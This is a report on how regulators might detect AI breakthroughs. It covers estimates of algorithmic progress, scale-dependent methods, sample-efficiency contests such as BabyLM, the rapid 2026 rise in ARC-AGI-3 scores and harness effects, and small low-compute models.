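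Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of post-training. He took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For each score, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he thought most informative was about 60-fold.

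*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured a different kind of efficiency, the cost of running models. It calculated the cost of completing a benchmark from the prices companies charge and the amount of text models read and write. The lowest price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and October 2025. Part of that decline came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove these effects, the paper used only open-weight models, which have little markup because any company can download and run them, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about a factor of 3 a year.

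The lowest figure comes from a training contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Comparisons of their records with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 imply that the compute needed to reach that loss has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Contestants can't change the dataset or make the model much bigger, so the contest leaves out two ways companies improve their models. Including rough estimates of the gains from better data since 2019 raises the figure to about 2.2.

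| Estimate | Period | What falls each year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | About 3 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Training compute for a given benchmark score | 16 to 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model with a given score, after adjustments | About 3 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Training compute for a given loss, at a fixed size and with fixed data | About 1.6 |

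The two estimates of 3 agree partly by coincidence, since one is for training and the other is for use. Other estimates for training fall between 3 and 16. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, says his current best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thinks earlier figures mostly leave out post-training. Early reasoning models alone gave roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which is about two years of progress at the older rate of 3 times a year.

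### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI's estimate is so high mainly because it measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can build. This is harder to measure because it involves a counterfactual, such as how well a 2012 design would perform if someone trained it with a modern budget.

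Catching up is easier because developers know that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can use distillation. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed, which would make later models look more efficient. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two such models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the commenter withdrew the objection. Later models may also have had more training aimed at benchmarks, which would inflate both figures.

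*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods that all developers shared became only 7.5 times more efficient. Better methods had their largest effects below the frontier. Some developers needed up to 61 times more compute than others to reach the same capability. A gap of that size between two companies is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because ordinary differences in skill can produce it.

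The choice of rate greatly affects how soon a capability falls below a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. The table shows when a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today (California's threshold) would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how long ordinary progress would take to match a sudden 100-fold gain.

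| Annual factor | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Ordinary progress in a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

A regulator who wants to know when many developers will have a capability should use a catch-up rate. If that rate is 16-fold a year, a threshold revised every two years would be badly out of date for most of that time. But a catch-up rate is a poor baseline for spotting new ideas, because distillation can reproduce a capability with little compute only after someone has built a model that has it. The last column also shows that whether a gain counts as a breakthrough depends on the baseline. A 100-fold gain is extraordinary if the normal rate is 3-fold a year, but much less so if the normal rate is 60-fold.

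Extending these rates over many years is risky. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites the range from 3 to 60, warns that continued progress could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on one consumer GPU. A rate of 3 times a year implies a reduction in compute of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues never observed a reduction that large in their data. They caution that modern methods may not let a very small model match a much larger one.

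### Methods that need scale

Modern methods may save less on small models because some of them work better with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in two stages. They first took a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, including older ones, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.55 gave a gain of only 1.33 together, or 2.7 when the researchers compared individual training runs.

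They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve of this form:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain:

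f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, that advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. At the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold for an early version of the transformer.

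Another scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Developers had followed a rule from 2020 that used too little data for large models, and researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. The improvements that don't depend on scale were worth a factor of 2.6, and all the improvements together multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the other improvements amount to only about 9% a year.

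The large-scale figures are much less certain than the experiments. The team had only eight older GPUs for three days, and its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction shifts the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The share due to scale-dependent methods is more robust than the total, staying above half in these tests.

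It may even be an underestimate. The researchers treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies, one that estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

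*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports similar experiments. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added improvements to a GPT-2-style model with 165 million parameters. Three methods that the team classed as useful at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training this small one. The team used earlier research to estimate that the transformer itself gives a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. It did not test the methods at several scales, so its results are weaker evidence of scale dependence than the fitted curves.

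These findings make a breakthrough harder to recognise in a small experiment. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6, which would have looked useful but not transformative. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse while improving large ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas do well at small scale and then fail at large scale. Testing at one size can't distinguish these cases, but testing at several sizes can show whether the gain grows with scale.

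On the other hand, a method that needs scale can't have its full effect without the chips that compute tracking follows. Forethought argues that limits on the size of training runs would therefore last longer than the usual threefold yearly rate of algorithmic improvement suggests. It also expects such methods to become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold, a gain researchers could hardly overlook.

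This is only partly reassuring, because a method can need scale and still stay far below a legal threshold. Josephson's colleagues estimated that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times more efficient than the LSTM at about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. Compute tracking would have missed the transformer when researchers first showed its value, and detected only the much larger models that came later. Even then, a large training run looks the same whether it uses an old method or a new one, so a regulator would have to test the finished model. The history of language models also doesn't show whether a very different method, such as the one Byrnes expects, would need scale at all.

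Josephson thinks companies with large amounts of compute will find scale-dependent methods first. The forecaster Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few of them can run frontier-scale tests. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. If so, the earliest evidence would come from the companies' medium-sized tests, which outsiders rarely see.

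### How much of the progress is algorithmic

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Older models such as Llama 2 were trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Newer ones such as Qwen3 were also trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and practice questions, much of it generated by other models. Anson Ho finds this plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar architectures, but they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model roughly a million times more efficient.

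*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separated improvements in the training recipe from improvements in the dataset between 2019 and 2025. It seems to show that better data accounted for most of the progress in pretraining. However, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a comparison that points to a smaller effect, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The importance of data probably depends on the measure, because carefully chosen practice questions can greatly raise a benchmark score without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text.

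Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He considers the 8-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, made no further discoveries, and trained bigger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing with scale, and the calculation would have shown steady algorithmic progress.

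The results on scale dependence support him. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the efficiency of one series of models grew 63% a year when they compared the models with an LSTM, but not at all when they compared the same models with an ordinary transformer. An office that tracks such a rate should therefore compare new models with a recent design, or it may mistake the growing benefit of an old idea for a new idea.

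Byrnes also suspects double counting in an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year. When a company buys more chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for one another, so the share of time they spend on useful work might fall from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who counts the chips at their usual rate of use has already included that gain as extra compute.

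To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal.

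The dispute matters more for spotting breakthroughs than for setting thresholds. Better data, better engineering and new algorithms all reduce the compute a capability needs, so thresholds have to fall whichever is responsible. But if Byrnes is right, new learning algorithms normally contribute so little that a sudden tenfold gain from one would be remarkable. He also takes the small gains since 2018 as weak evidence that researchers quickly get a new method close to its best efficiency, which would support his wider expectation of a sudden advance.

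### How well the estimates work as an alarm

Most of these estimates arrive too late to warn anyone. Ho and colleagues published their study in 2024 with data that ended in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its figure of 2 to 6 times a year. MIRI was much quicker, publishing about three months after the release of the newest model in its data. But a trend line needs several models, and each must be released and tested before it can add a point. If a company kept its best model private, that model would not affect the line.

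The error bars are also too wide. Anson Ho's 80% interval is 2 to 50 times a year, so a 50-fold gain in one year would not clearly stand out. His 2024 study assumed smooth exponential progress, and he and his colleagues warn that it can't measure changes over short periods. When they split the data at different years to look for a change of pace, only the split at 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gave a pronounced difference. Even years afterwards, they found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up overall, so this test would be of little use to someone who had to act within months.

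Methods that respond faster produce more false alarms. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. This is more likely because the two companies had different methods and priorities than because algorithms improved fivefold in a month, a rate of about 240 million-fold a year. Scher's trend line for one benchmark score gave a 30,000-fold gain a year, and the line for another score gave a twofold gain.

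All these methods also depend on knowing how much compute developers used. Cunningham and colleagues note that such data has been scarce since 2024 and ask companies to publish it. Scher left out some leading models, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because he had no good estimate of their compute. If Anthropic's co-founder is right that outsiders have overestimated the company's compute, they have also underestimated its efficiency by the same factor. A breakthrough would make this problem worse, because observers would probably assume that an unusually good model had taken an unusual amount of compute.

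Forecasters could make these estimates more useful by stating beforehand what results would surprise them. One reader of the MIRI post did this using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored about 66 on the capability index in September 2025 after roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The reader predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. A model below that range would be more than 63 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. An office could treat such a result as a reason to ask the developer how much compute it had actually used and whether distillation explained the score.

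## Tests of sample efficiency and skill acquisition

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on compute figures that developers keep secret. Learning tests partly avoid this problem because the tester limits the data or experience a system gets and then measures what it can do, whatever hardware it runs on.

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A large improvement in it is a plausible sign of a new idea, because developers can't get one simply by building bigger models. The standard scaling law shows why:

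L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L, N and D again stand for loss, parameters and training data, and E is the loss that no model can remove. A bigger model shrinks only the middle term. If a developer has divided compute between N and D in the best way, then αA ÷ N^α equals βB ÷ D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term altogether and could reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′:

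D ÷ D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the exponents from a 2022 study, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this ratio is about 8.5. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts it at roughly 10. A method that needed only a hundredth of the usual data would therefore have to learn differently. But the law describes ordinary training on text, and developers have other ways to trade compute for data, such as generating practice problems.

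### Learning in training and learning during a test

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He proposed instead measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system gains new skills relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. Two programs might play a new game equally well after an hour, but by Chollet's definition they aren't equally intelligent if one of them had already practised a thousand similar games.

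Language models can also learn an invented task from a description and a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. This quick learning can result from very slow training. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) compared ordinary neural networks with networks first trained to learn. The ordinary networks could learn almost anything but needed a lot of data. The others learned new tasks quickly, but only within the domain of their earlier training.

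A model that masters an unfamiliar game in a few moves may have needed trillions of words of training to learn that quickly. The advantage of Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would have to appear during training. Tests of finished models would detect it too, but they would also flag a conventional model that had received more relevant training.

### Contests with limited data

The main contest in sample efficiency for language models is the BabyLM Challenge, which academics have run each year since 2023. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. Its two standard tracks limit training text to 100 million and 10 million words. Entrants may go through the text ten times, with no limit on compute, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*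 (2026). The fourth round added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

In the first round, the best of more than 30 entries outperformed leading large models on tests of grammar and language understanding. New training techniques and extra passes over the text helped, while giving the model easier text first helped less. In 2025, a model trained to fill in hidden words won the 10-million-word track for language tasks. Its designers adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word. These entries refine known methods and don't suggest a different kind of learner.

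BabyLM would suit a small group with a new algorithm, because entering costs little and the results are public. If an entry matched its rivals with a hundredth of their data, the calculation above suggests that model size would be very unlikely to explain the result. But the contest mostly tests language. The small models that beat large ones at grammar in 2023 couldn't do most of what makes large models useful, so an office that treated their success as a sign of a breakthrough would have been wrong.

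Sample efficiency tests in reinforcement learning limit how long a program can play a game, rather than how much text it can train on. The best-known benchmark, Atari 100k, allows about two hours of play in each of 26 old video games. In 2021, EfficientZero reached a median score slightly above that of human testers under this limit. It learned a model of each game and used that model to simulate moves and plan. Its sample efficiency was a real advance, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says no large language model yet uses anything like its method in practice.

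Byrnes objects in the same discussion that such results leave out a program's simulated practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. This matters when looking for low-compute advances, because EfficientZero needs less real play partly because it uses more compute on each game.

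### The comparison with human learning

Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known recent argument that current AI learns very inefficiently. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He calls this close to a million-fold difference, but his own figures allow for a much smaller one. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

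He doubts that developers have improved sample efficiency much in recent years. Like Beren Millidge, he thinks they have mainly given models more and better data. For each skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and mark answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice. He also thinks this explains why open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, since distillation lets a rival copy data more easily than training tricks.

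If he is right, the normal rate of improvement in sample efficiency is close to zero. A sudden tenfold gain would stand out, whereas a tenfold gain in compute efficiency is within the range of estimates for an ordinary year.

One objection to the comparison is that evolution has trained the human brain. Dwarkesh Patel replies that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have supplied most of what an adult knows, though it may have provided good settings for learning. He adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models still need so much data for each new skill after their main training, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

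Another objection is that people learn from their senses as well as from words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's sensory experience, counted in tokens, may match or exceed a leading model's training data. But people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Gwern also uses this evidence against sensory explanations in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore, but he thinks their actual choices look too unremarkable to account for the gap.

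The strongest evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from an experiment with a simple platform game. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed the visual cues that people rely on, for instance by turning ladders, keys and monsters into plain blocks. When they disguised the main cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a program that had never relied on them. A fair comparison between a person and a program on an ordinary game would have to account for the person's prior knowledge, such as knowing that ladders can be climbed.

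Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's years of data. In the fairer test he proposes, a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and would then get 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm could pass, and that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what car companies did. The post gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged descendant of EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

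They also disagree about compute, which matters more for governments. The post argues that most plausible ways to close the gap, such as bigger models and more mental rehearsal, would use more compute than today's systems. Compute tracking would then still catch the advance. Byrnes expects a better algorithm to need far less compute. A jump in sample efficiency would therefore indicate that something new had happened, but not whether the result could run on a few chips.

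A commenter on Dwarkesh's essay thinks the field worries too much about this weakness, because upcoming models built with existing technology will be transformative anyway. On that view, slow progress in sample efficiency is evidence that this kind of breakthrough hasn't happened, but it gives little reassurance about AI in general.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure skill-acquisition efficiency. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The second version, from March 2025, uses harder rules. Leading models now score above 90% on both. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version, argues that training on very similar tasks helped them. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning,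 although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

The third version consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games use only ideas that the designers regard as basic to human thought, such as objects, simple geometry, gravity and other beings with goals. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has a series of levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier.

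Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public set would help less.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI used, then the score for a completed level is:

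level score = (h ÷ a)²

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, an AI that completes only the first three levels, matching the baseline on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

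ARC Prize set the baseline by testing nearly 500 members of the public and taking roughly the median number of actions among those who finished each level. The paper's claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from public game records that the average tester scored 48%.

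ARC-AGI-3's count of actions leaves out training, reasoning and any other computation between moves. The test uses unfamiliar games to limit the role of prior knowledge, but it can't adjust for how many similar games a developer used beforehand. For a language model, it therefore mainly measures learning within a prompt.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored 0.5%. The table shows later results.

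| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
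| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. That matches its score in OpenAI's harness, so the later scores probably also come from harnesses that suit each company's model. These scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

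ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models, which scored below 0.5%. The models often noticed that a key rotated an object but didn't work out what the rotation was for. They mistook new games for Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they finished a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next one.

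ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself compact, algebra-like notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. At its highest reasoning setting in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

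The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation in July, as Astra later did, and that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's record score to stronger logical reasoning. Anyone following the benchmark closely had a partial sign of Astra about six weeks in advance.

### What caused the jump

Part of the rise came from the harness. OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI already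 used both settings in its products, so the spring and summer scores had understated what customers' models could do.

In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97% came from the researchers, which is why ARC Prize chose a plain harness. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing specific to the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted them provided that testers clearly report the settings and the cost, though he noted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

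The headline comparison in September was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard one. But her title overstates the harness's role, since the score in the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

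The scoring formula also made progress look more sudden than it was. Because the formula squares efficiency, a model's score rises from 4% to 100% when it goes from needing five times the human baseline to matching it. Testers stop a run at five times the human median, so slower solutions score nothing. ARC Prize observed a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. A modest improvement in working out rules could therefore raise the score sharply.

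Even after allowing for all this, Astra was a big improvement, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it came from a new method, more scale or targeted training. ARC Prize called it a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. A footnote says that the harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but gives no such assurance about the training data.

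Targeted training is a serious possibility. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate many similar games and train a model on them. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but it protects less against practice on similar games.

Astra's other results are mixed evidence. A new way of learning ought to help almost everywhere, yet Astra scored 61.2 on one broad index of AI ability, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That small difference counts against a general breakthrough. But Astra's score rose from 22% to 65% on a set of scientific computing tasks and from 18% to 41% on a test of workplace automation. These gains make it unlikely that OpenAI had merely trained Astra to play puzzle games.

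Other companies' scores suggest that OpenAI had no method that its rivals lacked. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% on 13 October, about six weeks after Astra. That is very little time to discover a rival's method and build a leading model around it, so Google had probably been working along similar lines already. Smaller models remained far behind. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 also scored under 3%, while its larger Sonnet 5.5 had scored 72%. This pattern fits an ability that needs scale, although differences in harness or training could also contribute. If scale was the main cause, the jump wasn't a sign of a low-compute breakthrough, and compute tracking could have covered it.

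The same uncertainty arose over an earlier jump. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and a version that used 172 times as much compute scored 87.5%. Models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. Chollet, in remarks quoted by Willison (2024), called this a "step-function increase" too. o3 was an early example of the reasoning models that probably sped up AI progress, but a sceptic could reasonably have made the mistake of dismissing its result, because OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's public examples. The cause of the jump became clear only as other developers built similar models.

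### Value as a warning

The ARC tests detect large changes in ability well, but they give weak evidence about low-compute breakthroughs. Their designers have announced two step changes in about seven years. If neither was such a breakthrough, the false alarm rate is roughly 30% a year. Even if every breakthrough caused a step change, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.5, so a step change would raise a 2% chance of a breakthrough to only about 7%. Two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the tests would need a much better record to be convincing on their own.

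A failure is easier to interpret. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports the argument, from spring 2026, that AGI couldn't have arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved. This was reasonable if the test gave models a fair chance. The discarded reasoning shows that a poor harness can create false reassurance. Scores can also vary for no obvious reason. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, so small differences mean little.

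The developer sees the improvement first. ARC Prize sees it next if the developer grants early access, but may have little time to test the model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that the testing window was too short to run ARC-AGI-3 at more than one reasoning setting. The public learned Astra's scores on launch day, when OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of organisations and promised it to paying users within days. A government that relied on the published score would have had almost no lead time before wide release.

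Tests of sample efficiency in training could give more warning. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* thinks that someone could invent a prototype of a much more sample-efficient learner at any time, and that companies would then need about a year to scale it up. He compares this to a recent form of reinforcement learning that spread to every leading model during 2025. A public result in a contest such as BabyLM might therefore come about a year before the large effects, but a company that made the discovery privately would have no reason to enter.

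When scores jump on a test like ARC-AGI-3, testers can narrow down the cause by running the developer's previous model in the same harness on the same private games. This separates the model's improvement from the harness's. Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so a government could easily afford this. Testers can also try both models on new games in a very different format, where practice on games similar to the original ones would help less. If the new model still does better in both checks, testers have good reason to ask how much data and compute it took to train, which only the developer can tell them.

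## Sudden benchmark gains at low compute

Unlike frontier developers, people who build small systems usually disclose how much compute they used, often as a selling point. An observer can therefore look for small systems that score far above others that used the same amount of compute.

Sudden gains at low compute are easiest to see on a graph with the score on the vertical axis and compute, or its cost, on the horizontal axis. A line through the best scores at each level of compute slopes upwards, because more compute generally leads to a better score. Most new systems land on or below the line, but an outlier lands well above it. Its vertical distance from the line is the number of extra points it scored, and its horizontal distance is its compute-equivalent gain.

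ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* is a graph of this kind for the ARC-AGI tests, with cost per task on the horizontal axis. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026), the blogger mvakde objects that this cost covers only computation during the test, which makes large language models look much cheaper than they were.

In 2020 OpenAI proposed watching for efficient systems. It listed the least compute anyone had used to reach fixed scores in image recognition and translation, and invited researchers to submit better results. It thought record-holders were promising candidates for scaling up, and noted that universities often produce them. The transformer fits this idea well. It used about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to beat a 2014 system on one translation test, 61 times less compute than that system had used, and it later became the basis of nearly all LLMs. But the lists also contain five record-setting image-recognition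 networks, including MobileNet and EfficientNet, and none had comparable effects.

OpenAI also described a "tick tock" pattern, in which a new capability first appears using a lot of compute and refined versions then reach it with much less. Most outliers probably belong to the second stage. In the breakthrough that Byrnes expects, a small system would instead do something that no large one had done. It therefore helps to check early whether a larger system could already do the same thing.

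### Small models that solve puzzles

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had only 27 million parameters. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* reports that it beat far larger models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, on ARC-AGI, hard Sudokus and mazes. Its design was loosely based on the brain. A fast module worked on details, a slower one guided it, and an outer loop repeated the process to refine the answer.

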